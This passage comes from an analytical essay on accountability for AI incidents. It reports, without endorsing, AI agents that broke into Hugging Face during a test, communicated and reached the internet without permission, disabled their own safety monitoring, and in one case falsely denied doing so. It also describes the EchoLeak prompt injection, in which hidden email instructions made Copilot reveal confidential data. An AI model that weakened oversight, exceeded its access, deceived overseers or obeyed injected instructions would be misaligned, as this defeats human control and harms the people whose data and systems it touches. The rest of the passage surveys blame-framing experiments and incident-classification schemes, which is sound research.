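This case can be judged by the same three questions as the others. The agents departed from what OpenAI intended, as they would have with a bug, but the training had worked in the usual way, by making rewarded behaviour more common. People had also chosen the settings when alternatives existed. OpenAI has since adopted several of those alternatives, including monitoring for every test or training run in which its most capable models use tools. Perhaps nobody at the company could have foreseen an attack on Hugging Face in particular, but some of its staff had known since late May that agents were communicating and getting onto the internet without permission.

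Nguyen and colleagues are right that labelling an incident doesn't replace finding out who made which decisions. But investigators need evidence about the models' behaviour to know which decisions to ask about. For example, the finding about the agents that 93% of the discussed tasks came from the unsolved group gives investigators reason to ask managers who approved a test with so many unsolved tasks and why the agents had so little reason to stop.

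The two sides disagree about the remedy. Nguyen and colleagues' view implies that companies can prevent such incidents with good safeguards and accountable managers, while Mowshowitz's implies that safeguards will only delay the problem as models become more capable. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers expected better security controls alone to be insufficient. The July break-in can't settle the disagreement, because OpenAI's strongest safeguards were off. But if nobody knows how to train the tendency out of a model, running one without monitoring it is harder to defend.

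### What the outside investigators could ask

The most detailed independent account comes from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. They studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and spoke in some depth to nine of the company's researchers. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis.

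OpenAI set the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six were which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. The seventh, added at OpenAI's request, was whether the nature of the ExploitGym test had contributed.

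The agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked, and how OpenAI had investigated the incident and planned to prevent another. The investigators could therefore find causes in the test and the agents' reasoning, but not in the training, the missing monitors or the managers' decisions. The alert of 27 June fell within the period they covered, but they were not asked to judge how staff had handled it.

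Wijk and colleagues also could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it cut some context about how that model had been trained. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Because the transcripts were long, they left much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The researchers found no case of the model lying to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

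These restrictions don't make the findings wrong. OpenAI twice invited the investigators back and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps, and the investigators' work corrected the company's July account of what the agents had been trying to get from Hugging Face. The investigators were unusually open about their incentives. They wrote that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in and that this had affected some of their editing decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

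A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI, not the investigators, for the narrow terms, and asked for the kind of access that the NTSB has. That access let the NTSB examine Uber's staffing, oversight of operators and safety culture as well as its software. According to The Decoder, METR itself wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models and analyse their training data. This would help establish why the models behaved as they did, but finding out why managers kept the tests running would also require internal messages and interviews with the people responsible.

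### The October disclosure and the official inquiries

In October OpenAI disclosed two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. An agent that removed an obstacle merely to finish its work could fairly be called over-persistent. "Benign" is harder to accept, because OpenAI had also given persistence as one of the causes of the Hugging Face break-in, and weaker monitoring is dangerous whatever the agent was trying to do. The false denial needs a separate explanation.

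In August, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the break-in, according to *The great misalignment* (Gravestein, 2026). They wrote that the break-in showed the company was unable or unwilling to ensure that its products were safe. Nguyen and colleagues list those looking into the incident by 3 November as a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the individual attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. California, which has its own legal definition of a critical safety incident, had subpoenaed OpenAI.

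At that point, nearly everything the public knew came from OpenAI's reports, a conference talk by its staff, the METR and Redwood investigation, and Hugging Face's account. Nguyen and colleagues also pointed out that OpenAI had fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes, though that alone doesn't establish why it fired them. Officials with subpoena powers can demand information that the outside investigators' agreement left out, including who advised on 27 June that the test could continue, what they told their managers, and who approved the restart on 7 July.

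## How wording changes who is blamed and who answers

Nguyen and colleagues object to "rogue" and "misaligned" because they think these labels affect whom people hold responsible. Experiments suggest that wording can do this, although the effect of the words alone is fairly small. The clearest evidence comes from studies of traffic crashes, where researchers can reword a news story while keeping the event the same.

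### Three versions of one crash

Kelcie Ralph of Rutgers University and her colleagues read 200 news articles about crashes that involved people walking or cycling. In 35% of the sentences they analysed, the journalist did not say who or what hit the victim, according to Streetsblog SF's *Six Ways the Media Is Still Blaming the Victim* (2019). When journalists did say, they named the car rather than the driver 81% of the time. Hannigan (2021), in *Research*, a Rutgers article about the project, points out that nobody would write "person hit by hammer". Hannigan makes an exception for self-driving cars once they arrive, but even then, a sentence that names only the car leaves out the people who designed it.

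In 2019 Tara Goddard, Ralph and two colleagues tested whether such habits matter by giving readers one of three articles about the same invented crash. One used the standard style, and another made the driver the subject of the sentences and replaced "accident" with "crash". The third made the same changes but also gave crash statistics and described the road. Readers of the driver-focused article were much less likely to blame the pedestrian than readers of the standard one. The added context shifted blame towards the road and increased support for changes to infrastructure. Gizmodo reported that 93.4% of those who read that version supported such changes, compared with about 85% for each of the others.

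von Schneidemesser and Caviola, in *Language Matters*, repeated the experiment in Germany in 2025 with 1,537 people. Their standard article had the headline "Pedestrian hit by car", and their driver-focused one had "Driver hits pedestrian". The article with context added that the street had no pedestrian crossing, that drivers there often broke the speed limit, and that five pedestrians had already died in the city that year.

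| | Standard wording | Driver-focused wording | Driver-focused wording with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility given to the driver | 43.5% | 48.1% | 54.8% |
| Responsibility given to the pedestrian | 48.9% | 44.4% | 33.2% |
| Responsibility given to other factors | 7.5% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Readers who would revoke the driver's licence | 29.8% | 35.8% | 49.0% |
| Readers who supported redesigning the street | 66.9% | 69.9% | 72.6% |

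The new wording alone raised the driver's share by 4.6 percentage points. This is about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much individual answers varied), which researchers usually call a small effect. With context, the increase was 11.3 points, or half a standard deviation. Wording doesn't explain all of this larger increase, because readers also learned about a missing crossing and frequent speeding, which are good reasons to blame the driver or the road. The researchers had also removed a line saying that the driver had "overlooked" the pedestrian.

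This suggests that what a company leaves out of its explanation matters more than its wording. Amazon blamed "user error" for the deletion by its coding tool Kiro. A softer phrase would have changed little, but readers could have judged the claim better if Amazon had explained why the engineer's permissions were so broad.

The German results are weaker on remedies. Context increased support for police checks and reduced support for a campaign teaching pedestrians to cross safely. The rise in support for redesigning the street was not statistically significant. The experiment also can't show which words mattered, because the researchers changed several at once. They cite earlier research suggesting that "accident", the word an NTSB board member objected to after Uber's fatal crash, may have less effect than many institutions assume on whether English speakers think a crash was preventable.

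### When a person and a machine both make mistakes

Other researchers have kept the wording much the same and varied whether a person or a machine made the mistake. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) ran five studies of invented crashes, mostly involving cars in which a person and a computer shared the driving. One drove while the other monitored and was supposed to step in if necessary. When only one made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that one, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more.

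That difference varied a lot. On a 100-point scale, it was 16.9 points among 786 people recruited online, 10.7 points among 375 people who read about the crash in a realistic news article, and only 2.6 points among a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans who also read such articles.

The researchers warn that juries may be too lenient with manufacturers when a driver has also made a mistake. A gap of 2.6 points is weak evidence for that prediction, especially as people in the representative sample still rated the machine's blame at about 66 out of 100. The researchers also thought the press attention to Rafaela Vasquez, the operator of Uber's test car, was consistent with their results. But the people in their stories had only failed to steer away, while Vasquez had been streaming a television show, so the press had a better reason to focus on her.

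In the online sample, people rated a computer's blame at 68 when it did both the driving and the monitoring. When a human did the monitoring instead and also failed to act, the computer's rating for the same driving mistake fell to 57. A company may therefore reduce the blame on its product by adding a human supervisor, even one who has little chance of preventing a crash. Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone describes this danger.

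### Outrage at algorithms and at the people behind them

In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues told people about a technology company that hired almost no women because either an algorithm or a human resources specialist had rated female applicants lower. Among 770 people, outrage averaged 61 out of 100 for the algorithm and 73 for the human, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. People seemed less outraged by the algorithm because they thought it was less prejudiced than the human.

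The first 240 participants had not shown a clear difference, so the researchers recruited more. This makes the result a little less convincing than if they had planned the full sample from the start, but they found the same pattern in several other samples. In a sample of 1,503 people in the United Kingdom, the difference was 0.26 standard deviations. It also appeared among 155 Norwegian technology workers, and those who said they knew more about AI showed a larger gap, so ignorance of how algorithms work doesn't seem to explain it.

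Lower outrage at the algorithm did not always help the company. In one study, before people heard about any discrimination, they were angrier at a firm that screened applicants with an algorithm. Once they heard about it, their outrage at the firm was about the same whichever method it had used. In another study, people judged the firm slightly less harshly if it had used an algorithm, with an average negative rating of 54 rather than 60. In the last study, they were less likely to find the firm legally liable if it had used an algorithm.

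The assumption that people see algorithms as less prejudiced than humans may not always hold. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports the opposite, based on four studies with 1,252 people. Bigman worked on both projects, so the disagreement isn't between rival research groups. The result may depend on details of the story or on what people have recently heard about AI.

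Bigman and colleagues also tested how readers react when they learn who made the algorithm. In this study, 783 people rated their outrage from 1 to 7.

| Who or what discriminated | Average outrage |
|---|---|
| A human specialist | 5.85 |
| An algorithm, with no information about its makers | 5.52 |
| An algorithm made by a company known for treating women badly | 5.83 |
| An algorithm made by a company known for treating women well | 4.96 |

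Mentioning the makers raised outrage to the human level in one case and reduced it in the other, so telling readers that people built a system doesn't guarantee that they will judge it more harshly. An AI company with a reputation for caution might get similar leniency, even after an incident in which it had not been cautious.

### Does a humanlike AI protect its maker?

The experiments offer only limited support for The Present Age's argument that headlines about Grok's apology shielded xAI's executives. In another study by Bigman and colleagues, some readers read that a hiring algorithm formed its own tastes and opinions, while others read that it was a tool that processed data. Readers of the humanlike description thought the algorithm was more prejudiced, but their overall outrage at the discrimination was no different.

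Research on customers suggests that a humanlike AI may even make people less forgiving of its maker. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, found that people forgave a brand more readily when an algorithm had made a harmful mistake than when a person had. But the American Marketing Association's 2021 summary of the research for teachers, also titled *When Algorithms Fail*, reports that customers were less forgiving if the algorithm seemed human, used machine learning, or did a subjective or interactive task. All of these apply to chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok, so their makers probably can't count on much forgiveness.

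Companies can use such research to manage blame as well as to prevent harm. In Brooks's *Sorry, Siri*, Srinivasan advises firms to highlight any technological supervision of their algorithms, but says "it may be wiser to not publicize" human supervision. That may be sensible marketing advice, but it would also make it harder for the public to find out who was supposed to prevent a mistake.

None of these experiments tested the words "glitch", "hallucination" or "rogue". "Rogue" implies that software has a will of its own, so it might have the same effect as the humanlike description of the hiring algorithm, while "glitch" sounds more mechanical. Researchers could check this by giving people two accounts of the PocketOS deletion that differ only in whether they call the agent rogue. They would need about 400 readers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as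 that of the reworded German article.

### Who answered after an incident

Public blame may have little effect if a company doesn't have to respond to it. Richards, Benn and Zilka (*From Incidents to Insights*, 2025) looked for responses in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports. It contained 962 incidents when they downloaded it in March 2025. The database's editors had been marking reports as responses since 2023, and had found 163 response reports covering 48 incidents.

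Only five of the 163 were official statements that a developer or operator volunteered. In the others, journalists quoted a company or described how victims, parents or lawmakers reacted. The official statements included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages in 2016, and Google's statement about its Gemini chatbot, which had produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis. Richards and colleagues found that in such statements, companies promised to learn from the incident but explained almost nothing about what they had learned. OpenAI's post-mortem on flattery and Anthropic's on its server faults were much more informative, but both companies published them after the researchers had collected their data.

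When journalists obtained a comment, the company often blamed someone else. The publisher of Sports Illustrated, accused of printing articles by invented, AI-generated authors, said another company had supplied the articles and assured it that humans wrote them. After a tool for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson pointed out that customers could adjust it. Both explanations could be true, but they show how easily a company can pass on responsibility when several organisations are involved.

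Richards and colleagues conclude that knowing who is responsible does not make a response more likely. The same organisation had built and operated the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of the 48 incidents with a marked response. This is weak evidence that such organisations respond less often, because the difference between 16 cases and the expected 22 or so could be due to chance.

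The contrast is much clearer for incidents in which nobody knew who had built or operated the system. These made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents with responses. Most of them involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or voices made with AI, and the responses came mainly from victims, schools, police and lawmakers. At a New Jersey high school, for example, fake nude images of female students led parents to organise and politicians to propose new laws, even though police had recovered no images. The figures therefore show how strongly a community can react when it has nobody to hold responsible, but they aren't evidence that anonymous culprits are more likely to answer for what they did.

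Press coverage of Tesla crashes also seems to have changed as similar incidents accumulated. Reporters often blame the driver after a crash involving automation, but Richards and colleagues found that crashes into emergency vehicles drew more criticism of Tesla. In one article they quote, the writer counted a third such crash and asked why Tesla was "allowed to provide a system it admits is a beta". As in the traffic experiments, describing crashes as part of a pattern draws attention to the system behind them.

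### From statements to repairs

*What Comes After Harm?*, a broader 2025 study by Xiao, Zou and colleagues, gives a better idea of how often companies do more than comment. The researchers used a language model to sort what happened after each of 1,060 incidents from AIAAIC, another public collection.

| What followed | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| A public statement by those responsible | 51% |
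| An investigation | 34% |
| Legal action | 17% |
| Removal of content or a product recall | 11% |
| A penalty, such as a fine or dismissal | 11% |
| A change to the AI's design or development | 11% |
| A change in law or policy | 7% |
| Compensation | 6% |
| Permanent withdrawal of a product or feature | 4% |

Xiao and colleagues counted any public comment, including a denial, so their 51% is consistent with the five official statements that Richards and colleagues found. Tesla, for example, answered a lawsuit over a crash by releasing vehicle logs that suggested driver error. The language model's decisions about actions matched those of human reviewers 87% of the time, so small differences between the rarer outcomes mean little.

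Companies commented about four times as often as they changed a design. Some of this gap may be justified, because not every accusation is correct and in some incidents a criminal misused a reasonable product. Companies may also make repairs without telling anyone, and news reports would miss those.

Neither study compared companies' explanations with what the companies did next. Researchers could record whether the company in each incident blamed a bug, a user or its own design, and check how often a design change followed. They would have to allow for explanations that were true, since a company whose product did have a bug may only need to fix the code.

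### Blame as a clue

Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, take a more positive view of public blame. They agree that software can't be morally responsible and that companies may hide behind it. But they argue that people's complaints about an AI system can help investigators find what went wrong, and they divide these complaints into three kinds:

- **Ignorance:** people say they don't understand how the system reached its result, which suggests that its makers explained it poorly.
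- **Diminished control:** people say they couldn't override the system, which suggests that it took too much authority from them.
- **Condemnation:** people say the system did something it should never have done, which suggests that its design or use violated a widely shared moral standard.

Killoran and Park's main example is a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth. Families of patients who died allege that the company used an algorithm to refuse care that doctors had approved, although it knew 90% of the algorithm's decisions were wrong. They also allege that it counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth says the algorithm was only a guide and that human reviewers made the decisions. Killoran and Park argue that complaints in such a case can direct attention to the people who designed, bought or supervised the system, whom courts already know how to hold liable.

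The complaints about Claude in 2025 partly support this idea. They rose sharply on the day Anthropic's routing fault got much worse, but many users suspected a deliberate policy, so the complaints were better evidence of when the problem occurred than of its cause.

Reactions to news stories are less reliable than complaints from users, because they depend on what the journalist included. In the German crash experiment, some readers assigned some responsibility to something other than the driver or the pedestrian. When these readers had seen the standard article, about 65% of their explanations concerned the weather, darkness or similar conditions. When the article included context, the figure was 26%, and more people mentioned the road and its rules. An investigator who relied on the standard article's readers would have looked into the weather and might have missed the lack of a crossing.

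Killoran and Park want researchers to study how different kinds of blame relate to legal outcomes. Existing experiments can't show this because they mostly measure opinions right after people read a short fictional story. Jurors hear evidence from both sides, and engineers can examine a system's logs. Either group might discard a misleading first impression, or the first account might still influence where they look for causes.

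## How incident databases classify causes

A journalist's first account of an incident can influence research for years, because people who study many AI incidents at once rely on public databases whose editors work mainly from news reports.

### From news report to record

The AI Incident Database has taken submissions from the public since 2020. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) explains how its editors turn submissions into records. An editor first asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. If not, the editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters and attaches supporting articles or documents. The editor also names the alleged developer and deployer, the people harmed and the systems involved.

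None of these fields covers the cause. The guide advises editors to leave out their own view of anyone's intent, and explains that the database records allegations without ruling on them. This is sensible for editors who can't see a company's files, but researchers who want to count design choices have to look for them in the description or attached articles.

The guide suggests sorting incidents into misuse, failures and security problems. It defines a failure as harmful behaviour "contrary to the intended task or reasonable expectations". This definition puts bugs and bad designs in the same category, because a badly designed system can do what its makers intended and still fall short of reasonable expectations.

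The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of 38 mostly high-income countries, automates more of the work in its AI Incidents Monitor, launched in 2023. As of August 2024, according to *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025), a commercial service called Event Registry gathered global news, and its software grouped the articles into incidents and classified the harms. Each incident's headline and summary came from a single article, the one whose publisher ranked highest for web traffic.

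*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIAAIC's editors compile their records by hand and include controversies as well as incidents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts 2,249 records in AIAAIC and 1,505 in the AI Incident Database as of June 2026. AIAAIC had 20 incidents with "agent" in the title and the AI Incident Database had 16, but only six appeared in both.

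All three methods carry the press's framing into the data. Ledford's example is an Amazon recruiting tool that marked down female applicants. Some articles attributed the discrimination to sexist data, while others wrongly presented such algorithms as better judges than people. An article that blames only the data leaves out whoever decided to train the tool on it, and so will anyone who codes the incident from that article. The OECD's method was especially prone to this because it used one popular outlet's wording as the record's headline. Atherton and McGregor partly guard against it by telling their editors to avoid rhetorical framing and to add court filings or official investigations where these exist, but editors can't add facts that nobody reported.

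News coverage also affects which incidents the databases include. Ledford found that the OECD's recorded incidents affecting workers were concentrated in arts and entertainment, and cites the Hollywood strikes as an example of heavy coverage. Atherton and McGregor warn that the database may under-represent harm inside private organisations or through ordinary administration. A robot that hits someone is more likely to make the news than a default setting that costs thousands of people a little money each, so the databases probably include too few incidents caused by design choices like that setting.

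### Technical causes, harms and intent

Researchers label incident records using a taxonomy, a fixed set of categories, to make the records easier to compare. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) divides the main taxonomies into those that classify why an incident happened and those that classify the harm.

The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) covers technical causes. A coder records what the system was for, which techniques it used and what went wrong technically. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that the coder also marks each label "known" or "potential" and saves the supporting passage and the reasoning. A later reader can therefore tell a documented cause from an expert's guess.

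A technical label can leave out the human decisions behind an incident, such as how to word the instructions for people who rate a chatbot's answers. Coders gave the cause "distributional bias" to a Korean chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that fuller information could show, for instance, whether the instructions to raters had led to biased feedback.

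GMF is also of little use when a system works as planned. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that their database includes cases of harm without any technical failing, such as deepfakes, and suggest that coders need not apply GMF to those cases. England's 2020 exam formula would also be hard to code, because it did what Ofqual had designed it to do.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) developed a framework for recording harm. Coders separate tangible harm, which requires an observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, which often depends on social norms. They also record whether the harm has happened or might happen later, and put it in a category such as physical health, financial loss or human rights. This helps researchers compare consequences, but two incidents with the same harm can have different causes.

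In MIT's causal taxonomy, coders record whether a person or an AI system caused the problem, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. These three fields are general enough to fit almost any incident. But "intentional" describes the outcome, and people can deliberately choose a setting without wanting or expecting the harm that follows.

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues come closest to separating bugs from design choices. They distinguish design failures (roughly, bad plans), implementation failures (roughly, bad execution) and missing safety features. A missing safety feature is harder to interpret, because the builders may have rejected it, put it off or never thought of it. It can be hard to tell which happened even after a company has explained itself at length, as with OpenAI's lack of a flattery test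 in April 2025.

### CSET's six mechanisms

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, October 2025) added a CSET scheme for causes. The scheme sorts incidents by how the harm came about, using three intentional and three unintentional mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design (intentional) | The developer built the system for a harmful purpose | Apps that make fake nude images of real people |
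| Misuse (intentional) | A user does harm with a system against its developer's intentions | Hateful speeches in celebrities' cloned voices |
| Attack (intentional) | Someone exploits a weakness in the system | Prompts that get a chatbot past its safeguards |
| AI failure (unintentional) | The system makes an error, malfunctions or is biased | Wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition |
| Failure of human oversight (unintentional) | People working with the system fail to correct it | Cancelled UK visas after reviewers trusted a faulty voice-matching tool |
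| Integration harm (unintentional) | A working system causes harm in the setting where someone deploys it | Unpredictable shifts from Starbucks's scheduling software |

Hoffmann tested the scheme on a random sample of 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database. AI failure was the most common mechanism, contributing to 89 incidents (44.5%). Another 48 (24%) could have been either harm by design or misuse, because outsiders couldn't tell whether someone had built a model to do harm or had misused an existing one. Several mechanisms can contribute to the same incident, so the shares don't add up to 100%.

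The largest category includes both faults and decisions. One of Hoffmann's examples is an Arkansas algorithm that set hours of home care for people with disabilities. It produced incorrect results for more than 19% of recipients because it mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, which sounds like a bug. Another example is COMPAS, Northpointe's tool for predicting reoffending, which wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Both cases count as AI failures, although Northpointe attributes the COMPAS disparity to a choice between definitions of fairness rather than a malfunction.

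The oversight category has a similar problem. Hoffmann discusses driver-assistance crashes under it because drivers fail to pay attention, but also reports that US regulators traced the drivers' complacency partly to manufacturers' design choices. In many crashes, the car handed control back less than a second before impact. These details are in the full text, but a chart shows only that human oversight failed, which is much the same explanation as "operator error".

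### The rule for borderline cases

Hoffmann treats harm as unintentional in borderline cases unless there is evidence of intent. She acknowledges that intent is a spectrum and that many incidents result from negligence or even "reckless disregard of easily foreseeable harm". Outsiders rarely know enough about how the developers and deployers made their decisions to classify such cases with certainty.

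This is a fair reason not to accuse a company of wanting to hurt people. The rule probably doesn't determine Hoffmann's main results either, since it mostly affects the boundary between harm by design and integration harm, while AI failures alone account for 89 incidents. But it makes negligent design harder to identify in the records, because a company that ignored an obvious danger ends up in the same half of the scheme as one that could not have foreseen the harm. A company that publishes nothing about its decisions is likely to stay in that half.

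More evidence wouldn't fully solve this, because the scheme has only two values for intent. Ofqual knowingly accepted some wrong grades without wanting them, so "intentional" would be misleading and "unintentional" would leave out what it knew. Hoffmann suggests that future work could divide intent more finely. For example, it could distinguish between harm that someone foresaw and accepted, harm that someone should have foreseen, and harm that nobody could reasonably have expected.

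Such a scale would also need an "unknown" value, which would probably be the most common one. Hoffmann already shows uncertainty this way for the 48 incidents that could be either design or misuse. Doing the same for negligence would leave more gaps in the data but stop readers from mistaking a lack of evidence for evidence that nobody knew.

### A study that attributes incidents to developers

*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) attributes an incident to developers if they "deliberately designed" a trait that workers did not want.

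The researchers began with 1,256 incidents from the AI Incident Database. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 to find those that happened at work and match them to tasks such as legal research, which left 214 incidents. They described the AI systems with 12 pairs of opposite traits, such as practical versus imaginative and fast versus explainable. Separately, they asked 202 workers and 197 developers which traits an AI system should have for each task.

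The researchers counted a mismatch when the system showed a trait that workers did not want and the language model judged that the incident would not have happened without it. Of the 214 incidents, 179 (84%) had at least one mismatch. The researchers attributed a mismatch to developers if the surveyed developers had preferred the unwanted trait. They report that this applied to 74% of the mismatched tasks, although their counts (293 of 378) give 78%. The share was 79% in human resources and 44% in customer service.

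The main weakness of this rule is that the surveyed developers had not built the systems in the incidents. A South African legal team used a tool called Legal Genius, which invented cases that ended up in an urgent court filing. The study treats invented references as a sign that a system is too "imaginative". If the surveyed developers preferred imaginative tools for legal research, the invented cases would count as a deliberate choice by the makers of Legal Genius. But the survey described an imaginative system as one that would "bring new ideas", and a developer can want new ideas without wanting false citations.

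In the most common mismatch, which accounted for 59% of the mismatched tasks, the AI was "basic" when workers wanted it to be "precise". Almost any wrong answer fits that description, so much of the 84% may mean only that the systems made mistakes.

The rule can easily attribute tasks to developers even if their preferences are random. By the study's description, developers count as responsible if they differ from workers on at least one trait, and the published shares add up to more than one and a half mismatched traits per task. If a task had two, and a separate coin toss decided the developers' preference on each, they would agree with workers on both only a quarter of the time, so the rule would attribute 75% of such tasks to them. The reported 74% is therefore weak evidence that developers are deliberately building what workers don't want.

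The rule can also lead the researchers to clear a company too easily. If workers and developers want the same trait, the researchers attribute the incident to other causes. But a company's training can produce a trait that its own rules discourage, as OpenAI's training did with flattery.

The researchers found better evidence when they read individual cases closely. In one about Amazon's Flex delivery service, where software dismissed drivers with little human review, they quote an engineer who said its benefits "far outweigh the collateral damage" in the company's view. The quote is about the people who ran that system and suggests that they had weighed the harm. The researchers also recognise that employers put pressure on developers. It would be more useful to name the organisation and the decision, since an individual developer may have had little say.

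### Causes of incidents involving agents

Ezell and colleagues designed their framework for AI agents. It divides causes into three groups:

- **System factors** are choices in design and development, such as the training data, the feedback used in training, the system prompt and the code around the model.
- **Contextual factors** are the conditions in which the agent works, including its task, its tools and the information it receives.
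- **Cognitive errors** are observable mistakes in how the agent notices, interprets, decides or acts.

The framework treats an incident as a chain of causes. Cognitive errors come closest to the harm, but they arise from system and contextual factors, so an investigator who finds that an agent made a bad decision still has to explain what led to it. Much of the coverage of "rogue" agents stopped at the bad decision and would have been better if it had taken this further step. Ezell and colleagues use GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's remarks about South Africa as examples of system factors, so the explanation centres on OpenAI's training and xAI's prompt.

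News reports seldom contain the evidence needed to find these causes. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep logs of what an agent received and did, its written reasoning, details of its tools, and a history of changes to the system. Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw that meant hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. They could suggest a cause in each group from public information, including poor filtering and an inbox open to malicious messages. But they could not tell whether Copilot had failed to recognise the instructions as hostile or had recognised them as hostile and followed them anyway.

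The paper mentions an aviation scheme that has separate levels for organisational influence and unsafe supervision. The framework's three groups for AI agents contain no equivalent, so a coder could record a badly written system prompt but would have no obvious place for a manager's decision to skip a review.

### Coding the Tempe crash and the Kiro outage

The table codes two familiar incidents to show how much these differences matter. In the Tempe crash, Uber had limited the car's braking, and the car's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was not watching the road. In the Amazon outage, Kiro used an engineer's overly broad permissions. The codings are plausible, though other coders might reasonably disagree.

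| Scheme | Tempe crash | Kiro outage |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, core fields | Developer: Uber. Deployer: Uber, perhaps also Vasquez | Developer and deployer: Amazon |
| GMF | Driving; wrong prediction of Herzberg's path (known) | Software maintenance; bad plan by the agent (potential) |
| CSET's harm framework | Tangible harm: a death | Tangible loss, if the outage counts as harm |
| MIT's causal taxonomy | Person or AI; unintentional; during road tests | Person or AI; unintentional; after deployment |
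| Raji and colleagues | Design failure and missing safety feature | Missing safety feature, or implementation failure if the permissions were a mistake |
| Hoffmann | AI failure and failure of human oversight | AI failure and failure of human oversight |
| De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues | Outside the study's computer-based tasks | Depends on what the surveyed developers preferred |
| Ezell and colleagues | System factor: braking rules | Contextual factor: excessive access. Cognitive error: poor decision |

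Raji's categories retain the most information about the Tempe crash. "Design failure" covers the braking rules, and "missing safety feature" covers the disabled Volvo system. Both labels direct attention to Uber's design, without giving the company's reasons for it. Ezell's "system factor" does the same for the braking rules, although the framework was not made for cars. Uber's decision to remove the second operator does not fit naturally into either scheme.

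Under MIT's taxonomy, the coder has to decide whether a person or the AI caused the crash. Choosing "AI" omits the engineers, while "person" could mean either Vasquez or someone at Uber. The intent is classified as "unintentional", although Uber had deliberately suppressed hard braking. The timing is also hard to classify as before or after deployment, because Uber wrote the rules before the crash and was still testing the car on a public road.

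The AI Incident Database's deployer field creates a similar ambiguity. Atherton and McGregor's definition of a deployer includes any person or organisation that selected, operated or authorised the system, so both Uber and Vasquez fit. A record that lists both as deployers can't distinguish Uber, which wrote the rules, from Vasquez, who worked under them. That distinction is behind Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone.

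Kiro's outage might not enter the database. The guide excludes service outages unless they cause serious consequences, and Amazon said no customer had asked about this one. The rule is a reasonable way to keep ordinary downtime out of a collection about harm, but it also means that badly set permissions may go unrecorded until they cause a more serious loss. Wang and colleagues did find the outage in at least one of the two databases they searched, so an editor had judged it worth including.

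They coded it as "overextension of delegated authority", one of 12 ways in which they think interaction between people and agents can fail. This label fits the case better than "AI failure" because it focuses on permissions. However, they define it as authority that users grant for one purpose and that gradually extends to others, while Amazon said that someone had misconfigured the engineer's access. Their summary also describes Kiro as "bypassing required two-person sign-off", which implies that the agent evaded a rule, although Amazon had built a system in which the engineer's permissions were enough.

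In Ezell's framework, excessive access to tools is a contextual factor, and only system factors count as design choices. This makes sense when a customer has set up an agent badly, because the developer did not create the setting. But Amazon was both developer and customer, so its rules for permissions were as much a design choice as Kiro's code. Ezell and colleagues accept that the two groups overlap and advise analysts to choose whichever best helps them find a remedy. An analyst who follows that advice could classify Amazon's rules as a system factor.

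Kumar and colleagues at the software company Anaconda offer a way to record what remains unknown. Their registry of 487 agent-related events has separate fields for who acted, how the event was discovered, how much autonomy the system had and whether anything got past its safeguards. A coder could enter Kiro as an agent that acted without an attacker, and leave blank whether it had asked the engineer for approval. So few sources described how the safeguards had performed that the researchers left this out of their statistics. They also flagged 113 records (23%) as debatable about who or what had acted, even though a second reviewer had checked every record.

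### Several taxonomies at once

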